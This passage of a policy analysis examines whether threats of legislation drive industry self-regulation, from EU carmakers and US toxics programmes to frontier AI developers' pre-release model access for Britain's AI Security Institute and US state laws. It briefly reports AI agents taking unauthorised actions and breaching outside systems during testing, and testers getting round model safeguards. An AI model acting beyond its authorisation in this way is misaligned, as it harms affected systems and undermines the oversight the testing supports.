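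The Commission therefore kept its word, but eleven years after the carmakers' offer. The companies got a decade without a binding limit, and then several years to adjust to one, in exchange for a promise that most of them broke. A company in another industry could reasonably have concluded that the threat was real but that waiting for the law would not cost much.

### A threat that backfired: European freight containers

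The carmakers' talks ended in an agreement, but *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) describes a case in which a credible threat wrecked an agreement that firms had nearly finished. The standard international shipping container does not fit the pallets common in Europe, so European hauliers, railways and shipping lines used a mix of incompatible containers. In the mid-1990s a group of companies that combined road and rail transport set out to fix this through CEN, the European standards body. By May 1997 they had a preliminary design that could carry up to 33 pallets, while the comparable international container held at most 25.

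In 2003 the Commission proposed recognising the design as an official European standard, which companies would be free to ignore, and hinted that further legislation would follow if the industry did not adopt a common one. It never said what the legislation would be, and rumours spread of tax incentives, European funding only for users of the new container, and a ban on other types after a few years. The industry took all this seriously because the Commission's transport department had wide powers and a reputation for imposing rules.

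The industry split over the standard instead of finishing it. Road hauliers and the operators of barges and coastal ships, which had stayed away from the committee because taking part was expensive, now joined to protect themselves. The consensus disappeared, and CEN never called a vote. Opponents also took their case to politicians, who were much easier to reach than a technical committee. The barge operators argued that many of their vessels would carry three of the new containers side by side instead of four, a loss of a quarter of their capacity. The Council, which represents the member states, dropped the proposal after one round of discussion. The European Parliament endorsed it but made the container narrower to fit deep-sea ships, which meant it no longer fit the pallets. After a change of leadership, Commission officials came to prefer a different transport policy and withdrew the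 proposal in March 2008. The Commission also permitted a larger container that the existing rules had been due to phase out, so the threat to tighten the rules ended with looser ones, as Meyer (2013) stresses in the journal version.

Meyer explains the collapse by questioning two assumptions. The first is that companies mainly want to avoid regulation. Those that had designed the container might have welcomed a law that favoured it, while their rivals feared this standard more than regulation in general. The second is that self-regulation is open to the whole industry. Meyer thinks it usually works because a small group with compatible interests does it quietly and calls the work technical. A threat makes the outcome matter more, so companies that had ignored the group insist on taking part. If legislation is involved, they can also try to block it in new places, in this case the Council,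 the Parliament and eventually the Commission.

The account rests on one case and 18 interviews, and the threat was unusual. Carmakers could avoid a law by reaching an agreement, but a barge operator could best avoid one by preventing agreement, because officials cannot easily impose a standard that does not exist. Cooperation therefore made the law more likely for the companies that did not want it, and the Commission needed their consent. The change of policy inside the Commission might also have ended the proposal even if the industry had not revolted. Even so, the case undermines the claim that firms need a threat before they will regulate themselves, since the road and rail companies had drafted most of the standard years before the Commission threatened a law.

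### Promises and follow-through in the United States

American researchers have had better data, because factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the federal government every year since the late 1980s. Researchers can therefore compare companies that joined a voluntary programme with companies that did not. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their emissions of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined, and emissions halved a year ahead of schedule.

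*EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) estimated that the programme reduced participating chemical companies' emissions by about 28 per cent between 1991 and 1993. It also found that the prospect of legal liability and costly mandatory rules gave companies a strong incentive to join, much as the shadow of hierarchy would predict. Later studies cast doubt on the reduction. The programme measured cuts from a baseline three years before it began, so its results included cuts companies had already made. Two of its 17 chemicals also damaged the ozone layer, and federal law was already phasing them out. *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?* (Gamper-Rabindran, 2006) excluded those two chemicals, accounted for companies choosing whether to join, and found no reduction in several industries. *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their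 Promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) concluded that the fall in emissions continued an earlier trend. The threat of rules may well have persuaded companies to join, but it is doubtful that the programme reduced their emissions.

The chemical industry's own programme, Responsible Care, did worse. In the 1980s the industry's reputation collapsed, above all after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with six codes containing more than 100 management practices, and required its roughly 180 member companies to adopt them. Nash observes in a chapter for the National Academies that trade associations impose such codes in industries that citizens and government distrust.

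*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared companies' emissions and found that members had improved more slowly than non-members. The codes required certain procedures but set no targets for cutting emissions. Each company assessed its own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short. One of its board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox argue that a heavy polluter can use such a programme to hide poor performance, because membership makes it look like everyone else. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) also lists free riding among the obstacles to this kind of self-regulation.

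Responsible Care is an imperfect test of the shadow of hierarchy, since no official had promised to hold back a law if the programme succeeded. Companies' general fear of regulation was apparently enough to produce the codes but not to make firms act on them. King and Lenox contrast the programme with the nuclear power industry, whose association inspects plants. The association twice gave its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. The pressure on plants came from the regulator's existing powers.

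Critics did have some effect on the chemical industry. Its representatives told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that they had since replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article on King's research, says that effective programmes tend to have both pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation and an impartial check on whether members comply.

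Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which of those that had promised to police themselves did so. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily inspected both them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment. Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, attributes the result more to regulators' monitoring than to their threats, and reports Short's view that activists can do some of the monitoring.

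This finding is a problem for the hope that a threat alone will keep companies honest, but it does not apply neatly to threats of new law. The threat in Short and Toffel's data was to enforce an existing law against a particular site, which had often attracted attention by breaking it. Sites with poor records were also much less likely to keep their promises. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a related study by Toffel and Short, found that a site's report of its own violations was a reliable sign of better compliance later only if the site already had a clean record.

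### When the threat worked and when it failed

Threats were most effective at getting companies to make promises. The plastics, paper and car industries made commitments when legislation seemed likely, and the carmakers improved their offer within weeks of a renewed warning. They knew roughly what law to expect, they had a deadline, and a deal would prevent the law, at least for some years. The container companies knew of no deadline and could only guess at the law, and many of them saw the proposed agreement as the first step towards it.

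Keeping companies to a promise was harder, and this seems partly due to how the promise was designed. Before an agreement, the Commission could legislate as soon as talks broke down. Afterwards it had to wait for the carmakers to miss their target, and as long as they stayed roughly on course for the 2003 yardstick, they could not clearly do so until 2008. A government that accepts a distant target in place of a law gives up much of its leverage until the target falls due. A series of closer targets, each with the same consequence for missing it, would have left the carmakers less room to delay.

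Companies that kept up their voluntary efforts often had a reason besides the threat of law. Paper mills made money from recycling. Nuclear operators had a regulator that could shut them down. Inspectors visited the American factories that kept their promises. Carmakers had the weakest arrangement of these, with annual monitoring of the whole industry but no public figures by company for most of the period.

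These studies usually cover agreements that somebody signed, so they miss threats that companies ignored from the start. No one can observe what European carmakers would have done in 1998 without a threat, either. The American studies do have comparison groups, but the groups are defined by membership of a programme, not by exposure to a threat. The evidence that threats produce commitments therefore rests mainly on timing and on what participants said. It is suggestive, but much weaker than the evidence that commitments without checks disappoint.

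### How AI differs

Frontier AI has only five or six developers, while Responsible Care had about 180 members. Even among Europe's dozen or so large carmakers, some did almost nothing. With so few developers, officials can easily see who is holding back, especially as each developer has its own agreement with the institutes instead of going through an association. These separate agreements also give some protection against what happened in the container case. One developer can hand over a model without all of them first agreeing on a common standard, so a hostile competitor cannot block the arrangement from inside. That protection would shrink if a government threatened to make the institutes' tests compulsory for everyone, because smaller companies and those that publish their models for anyone to download would then have the same reason as the barge operators to join the argument.

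Most of these companies are also foreign to Britain. Even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, belongs to an American group. The Japanese and Korean carmakers show that a government can get commitments from foreign firms, but no carmaker could do without the whole European market. Britain's market is much smaller, and a developer that released a model there late, or not at all, would lose far less than a carmaker that gave up Europe. The carmakers' own governments also had no reason to tell them to keep their emissions data from Brussels, whereas the White House asked American developers in September 2026 to hold models back from AISI.

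The speed of AI development weakens the threat of law but makes broken commitments easier to detect. The European Union took more than two years to adopt binding limits on cars after announcing them, and the limits began to apply three years after that. A frontier developer may release several major models in that time, so a law designed for today's models could be out of date when it takes effect, and developers know this. But developers in practice renew a testing agreement with every release. Carmakers could fall short of their commitments for years before anyone could say they had broken them, whereas a developer that stops sharing models does so on a particular day, and the institute notices at once.

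Measurement is harder in AI than in any of these industries. A laboratory can measure a car's emissions in grams, so it was clear that 153 missed the target of 140. There is no comparable way to measure whether a developer gave evaluators a capable enough version of its model, gave them enough time with it, or did enough about what they found. A developer could therefore cooperate a little less with each model without ever clearly breaking its agreement. This makes it hard to carry out a threat to legislate if cooperation fails, because nobody can say exactly when it failed.

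## What happened in Britain when the promised AI law did not arrive?

Britain is a good place to test the shadow of hierarchy, because the prospect of a law on frontier developers changed a great deal while AISI's request stayed much the same. AISI asked a handful of companies for early access to their models. Between 2024 and 2026, the law went from a distant possibility to a manifesto promise, and then to something ministers preferred not to discuss. If the companies agreed mainly because they feared the law, access should have worsened as the law became less likely.

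### From a promise to no bill

In February 2024 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government argued that every country would eventually have to legislate on AI, although it did not want to do so yet. It said it might impose binding rules on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, depending partly on whether ministers could be confident that all the relevant developers would carry out their voluntary commitments. This came close to a conditional threat, since a developer could help avoid legislation by cooperating. But ministers gave no date or draft bill, and they had to hold an election within a year. In May a cross-party committee of MPs advised the next government to be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments proved insufficient.

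Labour promised a law before the July 2024 election. Peter Kyle, then the party's technology spokesman, said Labour would make the companies' commitments mandatory, according to a briefing by ControlAI, a campaign group that wants AISI to become a regulator. The manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. Labour won a large majority, and that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for a session of Parliament, repeated the intention in vaguer terms. In November Kyle, by then technology secretary, said legislation would follow within a year. ControlAI says the government also promised to turn AISI from an advisory body into a statutory one, in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for expanding the use of AI in Britain.

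In June 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the next session so that they could write a more comprehensive one that also dealt with copyright. A month later an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. The junior minister Feryal Clark replied, in a written answer published by UK Parliament, that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". Under this approach a medical regulator might examine a diagnostic tool built on a frontier model, but nobody would have the job of examining the model itself. When a peer asked in October about binding functions for the institute, Baroness Lloyd answered by describing its scientific research. In a Commons debate that December, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), an MP called it "profoundly disappointing" that no AI bill would come in that session.

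If ministers had only delayed the bill, they would have been expected to introduce it in the next session, which opened with the King's Speech of May 2026. On 20 May the Liberal Democrat spokesperson in the Commons was still asking, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, replied that the government had delivered 75 per cent of its action plan and did not mention a bill, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief, a parliamentary monitoring site. When the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked him whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, he spoke of "ongoing conversations on further policy".

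By then, people who asked for "the AI bill" wanted different things. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, one speaker called for a law covering every sector and protecting citizens and creative workers as well as consumers (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 2026). Such a law might have burdened a frontier developer very little or a great deal, depending on what it said about training data. Labour had originally promised a much narrower law, aimed directly at the companies AISI tests. In 2026 a developer would have found it harder than in 2024 to guess what law it was being threatened with.

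On 18 September 2026 the Guardian reported that government plans for compulsory pre-release tests had lapsed. Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that summer, also abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for the bill, and divided its work among several bodies. On 12 October the Cabinet Office, AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced new government measures on AI risk. The Cabinet Office and the new business and science department issued Narayan's speech that day.

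Burnham had by then raised AI's political standing by giving Narayan a seat at the cabinet table, but the October measures put little pressure on frontier developers. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) led with a plan to use frontier AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems, after two pilots had found more than 1,000. Ministers would also consider changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services, and would look at how to get serious incidents and near misses reported. They would work out the details with the operators who would have to carry them out. None of the headline measures required developers to give AISI a model. Instead, Narayan told them directly not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

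A law looked no closer in the following weeks. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also set out four principles, including independent verification, but Khan (2026) pointed out the next day in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that the government had still not committed to new laws. By 7 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was arguing that a British law could cause the country to lose access to the newest models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*.

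### What the developers gave AISI

The institute's early access to unreleased models appears to have been poor, though the record is unclear. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not let the institute test their newest models before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. An Anthropic co-founder told the outlet that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice. The government replied that such testing had already begun. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, published shortly before the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, did little to settle the matter because its first technical results came from tests on models that were already public. The institute gave the models colour names, so readers could not tell whose they were.

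Some of this probably had more to do with the institute than with the developers. In the same progress report, the institute announced that its technical team had passed 30 researchers and that it would open an office in San Francisco, close to most of the companies. An institute that small could not have tested every major model even if every developer had sent one.

Access improved later that year. In November and December 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025, three months into the bill's delay, both companies described how AISI had tested the safeguards on their systems.

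Ministers made their strongest claims about pre-release testing in 2026, when there was no bill. In February a member of a parliamentary committee complained to Narayan that none of the regulators the committee had heard from could forbid a new AI product. According to the UK Parliament transcript, he replied that Britain had instead built the ability to assess models in advance with the companies. In May he told the Commons that AISI was one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before deployment. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the Lords in June that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

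Narayan was more precise on 8 July, when he gave evidence to the Commons Business and Trade Committee (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He named Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies that gave Britain early access to their proprietary models. Asked whether this meant all their models, he said he did not know about the first generation but that AISI had evaluated all the core recent ones. His list is shorter than "all the frontier companies", as it leaves out Meta and xAI, whose Grok chatbot Dodds had raised in May after it produced more than three million sexualised images. Those two companies may have cooperated in some other way, but the minister did not claim that they had given early access.

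Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat on the committee, questioned the quality of the access. He said that AISI had been unable to verify how well the safeguards worked in the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that its tests of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had produced only interim results because the testing window was too short. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models, pointed to the safety documents published with them, and offered the committee more detail. Both could be right, since an institute can test a model fairly fully and still not have time to check the version the company releases.

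AISI had extensive access in other respects. In late July it ran 122 tests of Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the companies' filters against cyber misuse switched off, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Some agents took unauthorised actions during the tests, which added to calls for a law.

Access did not give AISI a say over releases, however. In the June exchange in the Lords, a peer said AISI had found ways around the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister did not contest this. She said the government had advised British companies on protecting themselves, and repeated that sector regulators were best placed to deal with AI risks.

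The arrangement faltered in September. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to AISI. It was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). In its announcement, Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access, including to international partners. Two weeks later, the White House's request to Anthropic and OpenAI was reported, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

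On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would keep its early access, and the Cabinet Office said it was already evaluating the latest generation of models. The interruption had lasted about a month counted from the first report about Mythos 5.1. Cavanaugh and Camilleri give 17 days, which fits a count from the reports of the White House request. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) says that Narayan credited close work with the US government and a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles, and that the Telegraph reported he had lobbied for the change. He said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the newest models, but also that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

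### Was Narayan's remark a threat?

Maynard had asked Narayan in July whether it was satisfactory that AISI could not compel companies to hand over their models. Narayan answered that legislation mattered less than the outcome, which was for Britain to be about the best place in the world to check models before deployment. To his knowledge, no country outside the United States had obtained pre-deployment access by statute. Britain was the only one with pre-deployment access to the three companies' closed models, although none of the companies was incorporated in Britain or trained its models there. He attributed this to "capability, not statute" and asked why the government should switch from a mechanism that worked. But he did not rule out that a statutory footing might "at some point" be an improvement.

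On 4 August, after AI agents had breached outside systems in several incidents, Narayan went a little further. He told Reuters that if circumstances changed and "it feels like regulation might be a way that helps us do that", then "of course, we will look at it". IT Pro's *Reports* summarised this, in firmer terms than his own, as a willingness to consider forcing companies to submit to testing before deployment if needed.

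The remark is conditional, but it is a weak threat. In July, Narayan came close to making the implicit promise that Halfteck finds in a legislative threat when he asked why Britain should change a system that was delivering. A developer could conclude that Britain would leave it alone as long as it kept sending models. Narayan said that ministers would look at regulation if it came to seem useful, but he did not say that a refusal would lead to a bill. A company could refuse to send a model and still be some years from any obligation, even if ministers then looked at regulation.

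In the simple model, the chance of a law was close to zero if firms cooperated and only slightly higher if they refused. If developers put these chances at 1 and 5 per cent, a law costing each of them 100 gave them a stake of 4 in cooperating. That might be enough to sustain an existing partnership but probably not to start one.

Several things made even the 5 per cent doubtful. Labour had the votes to pass a bill, but it had not produced the one it promised in 2024, and developers had no draft to read. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address, the kind of division Héritier and Lehmkuhl warn about. When Maynard remarked in July that Britain could not stop the models being released, Narayan, a minister, agreed and added that it could not stop capable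 Chinese models either. That was a reasonable point, but it was unlikely to make companies fear the government.

The minister may never have meant to threaten anyone. He may have thought that open threats would spoil a working relationship, and officials could have made threats in private that no public record would show. The events of September are better evidence, because the condition he had described seemed to be met when the voluntary arrangement stopped delivering early access. The government lobbied Washington and got the access back. Three days after the reports about Mythos 5.1 would have been a natural time to announce a bill, or even a consultation on one, and so would 12 October. Instead, on 12 October, Narayan said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), "We will legislate wherever necessary", then immediately added that the government would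 not look to law alone.

This does not quite prove that the threat was empty. The interruption was short, and the companies were doing what their own government had asked, so a British bill aimed at them would have punished the wrong party. Narayan could fairly have said that his condition was a lasting failure, which this was not. But a developer can predict little from a condition so open to interpretation.

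In the October speech, Narayan also made a historical argument for putting capability before law. He said that Parliament's laws to protect children in mills achieved little until 1833, when the state created a factory inspectorate of just four people. He concluded that government needs expert institutions as well as statutes. The example is a good one, but it also supports AISI's critics, because the 1833 inspectors got their posts and their right to enter factories from an Act of Parliament, whereas AISI has experts but no right of entry.

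### Did access fall as the law receded?

Put next to each other, the two records look like this:

| Period | Prospect of a British law | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| February to June 2024 | Conservatives make a case for future rules; Labour promises binding ones | Reports of withheld models; published tests cover public models only |
| July 2024 to May 2025 | Labour takes office and promises a bill within a year | Joint pre-release tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models |
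| June to December 2025 | Ministers delay the bill; none comes in the session | Tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards |
| January to August 2026 | New session, still no bill; Narayan would "look at" regulation | Early access to the main models of three developers |
| September 2026 | Plans for compulsory tests have lapsed | Anthropic withholds models; White House asks for a hold |
| October to December 2026 | New measures without a duty to submit models | Early access resumes |

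AISI's access improved on the whole as the prospect of a law faded, and seems to have been widest in the first half of 2026, when the government was no longer giving a date for a bill. This contradicts the simplest version of the shadow of hierarchy, in which developers cooperate with AISI because a British law is coming.

Events between April and December 2024 fit the theory, but they have other possible explanations. Labour's election victory made a law much more likely, and over the same period the British institute went from testing public models to testing unreleased ones. However, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August, and the two institutes ran the first published pre-release tests jointly. The British institute was also growing, having started the year with very little to offer developers. Any of these factors could have led to the change without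 Labour's manifesto promise of a law.

Labour's promise was also poorly designed to put pressure on companies. It was unconditional, so companies could not avoid the law by cooperating. It would have made existing commitments binding, so a company already keeping them had little to lose. The Conservative position of February 2024 had the right condition but no urgency, and Narayan's remarks in 2026 had a version of the condition but little to make it credible. Britain never made a threat that was both likely to be carried out and clearly avoidable by cooperating. That kind of threat ought to work best, so Britain's record is a weaker test of the theory than it first appears.

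The threat of a law may also have had its effect early. Developers that set up procedures for working with AISI in late 2024, when a bill seemed to be on its way, could continue with little extra effort after it was delayed. But this explanation is consistent with almost any outcome except an immediate collapse in access, so the British record provides little evidence for it.

A weaker threat might also lead developers to give AISI less access rather than refuse it, as Segerson and Miceli's model suggests. The compressed testing window for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the unverified configuration of GPT-5.5 are consistent with this. They are also consistent with developers releasing models faster than before, leaving AISI with more of them to test. Outsiders can't distinguish between these explanations without published figures, going back to 2024, for how many days AISI got with each model.

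The order of events suggests that September's decline was not the delayed fall that the theory predicts. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, before the Guardian reported that the plans for compulsory tests had lapsed, although the company may well have known sooner. Access then returned without any new prospect of a law. Both the decline and the recovery followed decisions in Washington. The missing law may still have mattered indirectly, because a company caught between two governments will consider what each can do to it, and the British government could do very little. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how an American government directive in June led Anthropic to suspend its newest models for every customer. A British bill would have had to threaten very serious consequences to carry as much weight.

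Too much else was changing for Britain's record alone to isolate the effect of the law. AISI's technical staff had grown from about 30 to more than 100, which made its testing more useful to the companies. Models had become dangerous enough, especially in cybersecurity, that developers had their own reasons to want expert testers and to avoid surprising the government. Parts of the European Union's AI Act that require developers to test their models took effect in August 2026, so the companies could have been cooperating in the shadow of European rather than British law. The evidence on access also comes largely from ministers, who had reason to describe it generously because they were defending the absence of a bill.

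Three American-owned developers gave AISI early access during long periods when no British law was in prospect, so an imminent British law was not necessary for that access. This does not show that they would have done the same if no government anywhere had been likely to regulate them, or how much they would give up if AISI asked for something more demanding, such as a delayed launch.

A letter from Anthropic on 4 December gives a small indication of what happened. The Commons committee had asked for the unredacted version of a report by METR, an independent evaluator, on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused in the letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), because the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers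 move faster. White also wrote that the company greatly valued its work with AISI and looked forward to continuing it.

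## What happened in the United States when Congress stalled and Washington moved to override state laws?

Britain had one government that promised a law and then let the promise lapse. Developers in the United States could expect rules from Congress, the president or any of the fifty state legislatures, which wanted different things. By December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier models, but several states had, and the Trump administration wanted to override those laws.

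### Voluntary commitments, an order and a vetoed bill

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These included having people inside and outside the company attack their models before release to find dangerous abilities. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. Both sides described a law as the next step, so keeping the commitments offered the companies no way to avoid one. Some executives asked for a law. Two months earlier Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most capable models.

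In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety-test results to the federal government. He did not order them to hand over models, so testing by the new institute still depended on their consent. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (PPC Land, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed their testing agreements five months earlier, and both stayed in them and later renegotiated. The voluntary arrangement outlasted the binding duty to report, but that duty was light and the agreements had never depended on it.

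When OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the federal institute on 29 August 2024, the nearest threat of law came from California. In the last days of that month the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. On the day of the signing, Altman wrote on X that "we think it's important that this happens at the national level". A week earlier, OpenAI had told the bill's author that such rules should come from the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month after the signing.

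OpenAI evidently found federal testing useful as an argument against a state law, but the timing proves little more than that. Altman had said four weeks earlier that the company was working on an agreement with the institute, and Anthropic, which signed at the same time, had told Newsom that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs.

### What California and New York require

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model they release. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent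 danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It applies from 1 January 2027, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed that June was tougher and would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to the Californian law.

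These laws have some force. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The plaintiffs cite the Californian act to argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying its AI acted autonomously.

But neither state obliges a developer to give a model to government testers. SB 53 comes closest by requiring a company's report on a new model to say how far outside evaluators took part, and a company that has worked with CAISI can report that work there. Once the two laws had passed, the remaining threat was a stricter law, closer to SB 1047 or the first version of the RAISE Act.

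### Relief from state law in return for testing

OpenAI twice proposed linking relief from state AI rules to voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In its March 2025 suggestions for the administration's AI Action Plan, it argued that companies that voluntarily gave the government access to their models should get relief from state rules on frontier AI. In August, while California was debating SB 53, it asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or the European Union's code of practice. Under either plan, a developer would have had a strong reason to sign an agreement with CAISI and stay in it.

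OpenAI's lobbying is the clearest sign in the American record that a developer connected voluntary testing with escape from binding law, but it is evidence from only one company. OpenAI had by then been sending models to the institute for months, so it may have been asking for legal relief in return for testing it would have done anyway. Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed SB 53, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against a long ban on state laws.

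Neither government took up the offer. California's final law allows officials to recognise equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents, but developers get no exemption for signing a testing agreement. Federal politicians tried to give developers relief from state laws without asking for testing in return.

The first attempt to override state laws came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The Senate tied this moratorium to federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. The moratorium would have covered every developer, including any that had never given CAISI access to a model.

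In December 2025, after Congress had again declined to act, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened states with the loss of some federal grants. He also asked advisers to draft a bill that would override state laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. The order put the Commerce Department in an odd position because CAISI, which asks developers to share their models for testing, is part of the department. The department was now working to free all developers from state AI laws, whether or not they shared their models.

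For a developer, the ten-year moratorium would have been nearly as good as a permanent ban on state laws. At the earlier discount of one fifth a year, a stake of 30 is worth about 3 if the states cannot carry out their threat for a decade.

There is little sign that state legislators would have gone easier on companies that cooperated with CAISI, as that calculation assumes. California did not reward cooperation when OpenAI asked it to, so the moratorium would probably have taken little leverage from the institute.

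### What the federal proposals of 2026 would do

In 2026 members of Congress stopped proposing to override state laws without creating federal duties in return. The main proposals either did both or created federal duties without an override.

| Proposal | Duties on developers | Government testing | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, House discussion draft (June) | Publish safety frameworks; fines of up to $1 million a day | Obernolte's separate bill would establish CAISI in law | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
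| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's Senate draft (September) | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks; government could block a release | Negotiators disagree over who runs the tests | Would override them; no text published |
| Warner's Senate bill (September) | Give access to models 45 days before release; write safety plans; report incidents | New AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Apparently no override |
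| Cantwell's framework (October) | Meet federal standards; accept audits; report incidents | NIST sets standards; government and outside groups test continuously | Left open |
| Anthropic's leaked bill (October) | Government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Evaluators would need no licence | Would override some; company is revising the wording |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the House draft on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes duties much like California's, with the same $500 million revenue threshold and a nearly identical definition of catastrophic risk (death or injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage). Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York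 and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards.

The draft would change fairly little in the present duties of a company already complying with SB 53, and would mainly protect it from later state laws. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that it would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Because the federal duty concerns publishing, not testing, CAISI would still have to ask for models, and for three years no stricter state law on model development could put pressure on companies to agree.

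The draft would leave states free to regulate how people use and deploy AI. It is unclear whether a state could require tests before a model's release, because a pre-release test falls somewhere between development and deployment. If courts allowed such requirements, part of the threat of state law would remain.

The Senate draft is much tougher. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the government could block a model's release, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating the draft with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Stan's sources were Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks, and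 the negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have.

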